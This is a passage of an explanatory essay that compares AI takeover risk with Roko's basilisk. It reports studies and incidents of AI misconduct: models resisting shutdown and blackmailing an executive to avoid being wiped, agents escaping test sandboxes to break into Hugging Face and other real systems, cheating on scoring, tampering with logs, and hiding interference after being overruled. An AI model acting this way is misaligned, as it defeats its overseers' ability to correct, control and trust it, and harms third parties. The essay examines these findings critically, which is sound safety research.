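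Their confidence is hard to justify even if each part of their case is plausible. Suppose superintelligence arrives, with a 95% chance that its goals are wrong, a 95% chance that it then tries to take over, a 95% chance that it succeeds and a 95% chance that it then kills everyone. The chance that everyone dies is 81%, which is alarming but leaves about a one in five chance that they are wrong. Thompson's model also gives some reason to question the step from takeover to extinction.

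They recommend a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with international monitoring of any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

### Losing control without a revolt

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, notes that governments need ordinary people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and that companies need them as workers and customers. This gives people influence that doesn't depend on elections. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will need people much less.

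Each change might look sensible at the time. A ministry that replaces 1,000 clerks with AI saves money and answers letters faster. It also loses 1,000 people who could have refused an unlawful order or told a newspaper about it. The companies that rely most on AI grow rich and lobby for favorable laws that let AI replace more people. A country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Butler described a similar gradual dependence in *Erewhon*, but he did not explain how it would weaken people's control over their governments.

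Carlsmith's 5% leaves out this passive kind of loss of control, because he considered only AI systems that seek power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by income from AI to one funded by oil, which can ignore its taxpayers. But Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. The reply is that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the need for people will disappear. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems, which would leave people in charge.

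This disagreement is easier to investigate than one about a sudden takeover. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people's share of income and their ability to overrule automated decisions should not fall much as AI spreads. A steady fall in both across many countries would be evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view, long before people had permanently lost control.

### The argument beside the basilisk

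None of these accounts involves an AI that cares who helped to build it. Instrumental convergence doesn't give an AI a reason to care either, because punishing people for not donating money years earlier wouldn't gain it resources or protect it from being switched off.

| | Loss of control | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: machines become far more able than people | Usually | Yes |
| Step 2: one machine holds power that no one can challenge | In some versions | Yes |
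| Step 3: it punishes people who knew of it and did not help | No | Yes |
| Step 4: expecting the punishment can move people now | No | Yes |
| Step 5: so it is rational to give money or work | No, though some people give for other reasons | Yes |
| Cause of the harm | Unintended goals, human misuse or growing dependence on AI | A deliberate policy of punishment |
| Does the danger depend on the reader's belief? | No | Yes, it threatens only people who know of the AI |
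| What could count against it | AI systems that stay easy to correct as they become more capable, or reliable ways to check their goals | Showing that an AI would gain nothing by punishing people |
| Advice | Test AI systems, limit them, and slow down or stop if necessary | Help to build the AI (popular version), or change its goal (Roko) |

A loss of control would put a farmer who had never heard of AI in as much danger as an AI researcher. Beliefs can still change the size of the risk, because people who expect a disaster may take precautions, or may hurry to build AI before a rival does. But the danger doesn't depend on the AI predicting or responding to those beliefs.

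### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian wager

Some critics see little difference between the two arguments, because both would justify sacrifices now to avoid a terrible but speculative harm. Barrett and Baum invite this comparison when they write that the stakes are high enough to take the possibility of a superintelligence catastrophe seriously even if its probability is small, since Pascal's mugger could use the same reasoning. Whether the criticism is fair depends on how small the probability is.

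In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the average was about 16%.

Superforecasters, people with good records of predicting events, have been less worried than experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

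People who have studied the same argument can still disagree enormously about the risk. Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's work and give their own estimates. Soares gave more than 75%, and Thorstad gave about one in 5 million.

There are good reasons to distrust all these figures:

- Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, but the median answer was 10%, twice as high.
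- Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Being good at building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society.
- Small changes in presentation can matter a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed members of the public examples of very unlikely events before asking about extinction from AI, their median answer fell from a few percent to roughly one in 30 million.
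- Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and records on other questions may not carry over. Both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

These weaknesses leave us not knowing the probability, but they don't show that it is tiny. If the superforecasters' 0.4% is right, the expected loss among the 8 billion people alive today is 32 million lives. We can think that worth preventing without counting astronomical numbers of future people or having a theory of how to treat minute probabilities. If Thorstad's figure is right, the expected loss is 1,600 lives. Malaria kills more people than that every two days, so the case for giving AI priority would have to rest mainly on the vast number of people who might live in the future. The charge of Pascalian reasoning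 would then have some force, so critics who make it first have to argue that the probability is very low.

A precaution may also have only a small chance of preventing a disaster, even when the disaster is likely. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%. It has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, but it saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. Airlines and governments pay for precautions with worse odds than that, and people don't usually call this Pascal's mugging. It is hard, though, to know whether the programme lowers the risk by that much.

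Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson's model suggests that this could make losing control more likely, because a powerful AI that doesn't care about the future has no reason to leave people anything. The victim in Pascal's mugging is similarly unsure whether paying will help or harm, and he can't do much to find out. AI developers can at least build patient and short-sighted agents while both are still weak, and compare what they do.

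## What AI systems have been seen to do

Researchers can give today's AI systems small opportunities to deceive people, resist being switched off or exceed their instructions, though they can't yet study a system with a good chance of ruling the world. The break-ins of 2026 added evidence from outside simulations.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated offices. According to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, the researchers gave the models harmless goals, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and let them act without supervision. In the best-known scenario, the model read in the company's emails that an executive planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

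| Model | Runs with blackmail | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Standard |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Standard |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Standard |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Standard |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Standard |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

DeepSeek-R1's rate, which Fortune (2025) called the lowest, is the lowest only among the first five models. The other three had much lower rates, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The Decoder reports that the 96% figure comes from a text-only version of the test and that Anthropic had tailored the scenarios to its own models. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely Claude would be to blackmail someone in a real office.

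This is ordinary blackmail, because the model already exists and the executive can read its email and give in before five o'clock. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about acausal blackmail. The results do fit instrumental convergence. In one run, a model whose goal was to serve American interests wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", and gave this as a reason for blackmail. But what a model writes before it acts doesn't always accurately describe what caused the action.

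The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If the model had only been playing a part, it should have blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that it was being tested.

### Resisting shutdown and hiding things

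Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would switch it off. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they explained that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. It fell to 2% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

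A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for problems. The resistance disappeared, as it did when the team told the models that they would be wiped out and replaced by something better. A system trying to survive should have resisted most in that case, so conflicting instructions explain these results better than a wish to stay alive. Thorstad also points out that the models had no opportunity to do serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. Still, an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

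In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

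Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it is working on because it thinks the experiment will stop another model from withdrawing its consent. Its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

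Twenty runs is a small sample. If Gemini hides its interference in 11 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until some models misbehaved, a model with a low score may just have a different weakness.

In another of the simulations, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to help him hide a suspicious payment from investors. In one run, the model complied and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it passed information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop.

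Lynch and colleagues also cite a real case. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. As with the invented executive, the pressure came from an existing system and was aimed at reversing one particular decision.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model with reduced safeguards carried out most of this activity.

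Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on every problem in the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorized message board.

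Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and announced two days later that its agents were responsible.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers this a loss of control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that the agents also "took control of a large part of OpenAI". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the incident met that definition for some days in July. It doesn't clearly meet the stricter definition, under which people can't regain control or can do so only at great cost. OpenAI contained the agents, but Hugging Face's security team had to spend two weeks dealing with the consequences.

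The agents exceeded their authority on a large scale to get a better score on a test. No evidence has emerged that they wanted power over people or planned to do anything after passing it.

### Incidents since July

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in three of them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

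In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved later that month because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

There have been more cases since October:

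- **Epoch AI's website.** On 20 October about 40 agents run by a company called Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch AI's live site for confidential information, and some pretended to be Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist and had told them repeatedly never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes that Epoch couldn't confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
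- **A script to copy email.** On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.
- **A false murder tip.** Auton AI News' *Anthropic AI Agent Filed False Murder Tip Autonomously* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent sent police false information about a murder. If that is accurate, the agent did something alarming that gave it no obvious advantage, which looks more like a bad mistake than a search for power.

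California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted during an internal investigation to at least 80 cases in which its agents acted outside their limits. It says about 700 agents took part in the July attack and carried out about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the state has singled it out for a problem the whole industry shares. No court has tested the claims.

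People have also begun to blame AI for things it probably didn't do. After computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the Homeland Security Secretary said a contact suspected that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

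### Whether the systems were after anything

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and thought they were close to holding conversations with them. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on deceptive AI risks repeating these mistakes. It criticizes the research for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking control conditions and using words such as "scheme" that assume what the experiment is supposed to show.

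In one well-known experiment, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". If the model then disables a safeguard, it may just be following instructions. A good control would give the same model the same opportunity but leave out those two phrases.

Anthropic's blackmail scenario is contrived too. A member of the company's alignment team said the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The experiment still shows what a model can do, but not how often models would do it in ordinary use.

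Collecting reports from real users can avoid artificial scenarios, but many of those reports are jokes, role-play or plain errors. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) excludes these, along with cases where a user tricked the AI into misbehaving, and counts a false statement only if there is evidence that it served some goal.

The July intrusion involved real computers, so a contrived story can't explain it. On the sceptical reading, OpenAI set up its test badly and the agents did what it had asked. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

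Later findings make this harder to accept in full. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A faulty barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part after writing that another agent's activity was malicious, so the models could recognize an attack.

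One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the blog suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008 for a robot whose only goal was to play chess, since an agent with a mundane, temporary goal can still break into someone's computers if that helps achieve it.

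The sceptics have a stronger case about lasting aims. The argument about AI takeover depends on systems that keep pursuing power, but an agent that cheats to pass a test has no further use for power once the test is over. Nobody has shown that any of these agents kept pursuing it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, whether agents actively try to deceive people, and whether they would behave worse in other circumstances.

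### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

The stories themselves might be part of the cause. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. If most of the cornered machines in the pretraining text fight back, a model described as a cornered machine may predict that it fights back too, and act accordingly, without needing to fear anything. This is a more direct way for a story to fulfill itself than hyperstition, because nobody has to believe the story.

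In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, so an office with emails to send was unfamiliar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

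They then trained models on documents about how Claude should behave and on invented stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without removing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. A small set of chats in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked even better. It reduced misbehaviour as much as a set of rehearsals for the test 28 times larger. Silicon Canals published a correction in October 2026 because it had described science fiction as a proven cause.

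Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But according to a footnote, Sonnet 4.5 still blackmailed in under 1% of runs, and later models may have read about the test during pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stories more directly by training small language models from scratch on different text. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, each with one harmful and one acceptable answer. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of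 the questions.

| Training text | Harmful answers, situations covered | Harmful answers, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised the rate of harmful answers by six percentage points where the documents matched the questions, but did not raise it elsewhere. The higher rate, 51%, is about what you would get by tossing a coin. The good examples had a far larger effect, which also carried over to new situations.

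Filtering out discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed news and technical writing as well as stories about evil robots, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

After further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still gave harmful answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognize bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to train away. However, bad examples added late in pretraining could have a lasting harmful effect.

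Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far less capable than commercial ones and that choosing between two answers isn't the same as acting. They also trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

Training can also produce hostile behaviour without the influence of fiction. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The study may be a better guide to the July intrusion than science fiction, since those agents were also cheating on a test.

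None of these experiments used stories about an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, so nobody knows whether training on text about the basilisk has affected any models. For developers who are worried, the results favour adding better examples to the training data over deleting bad ones.
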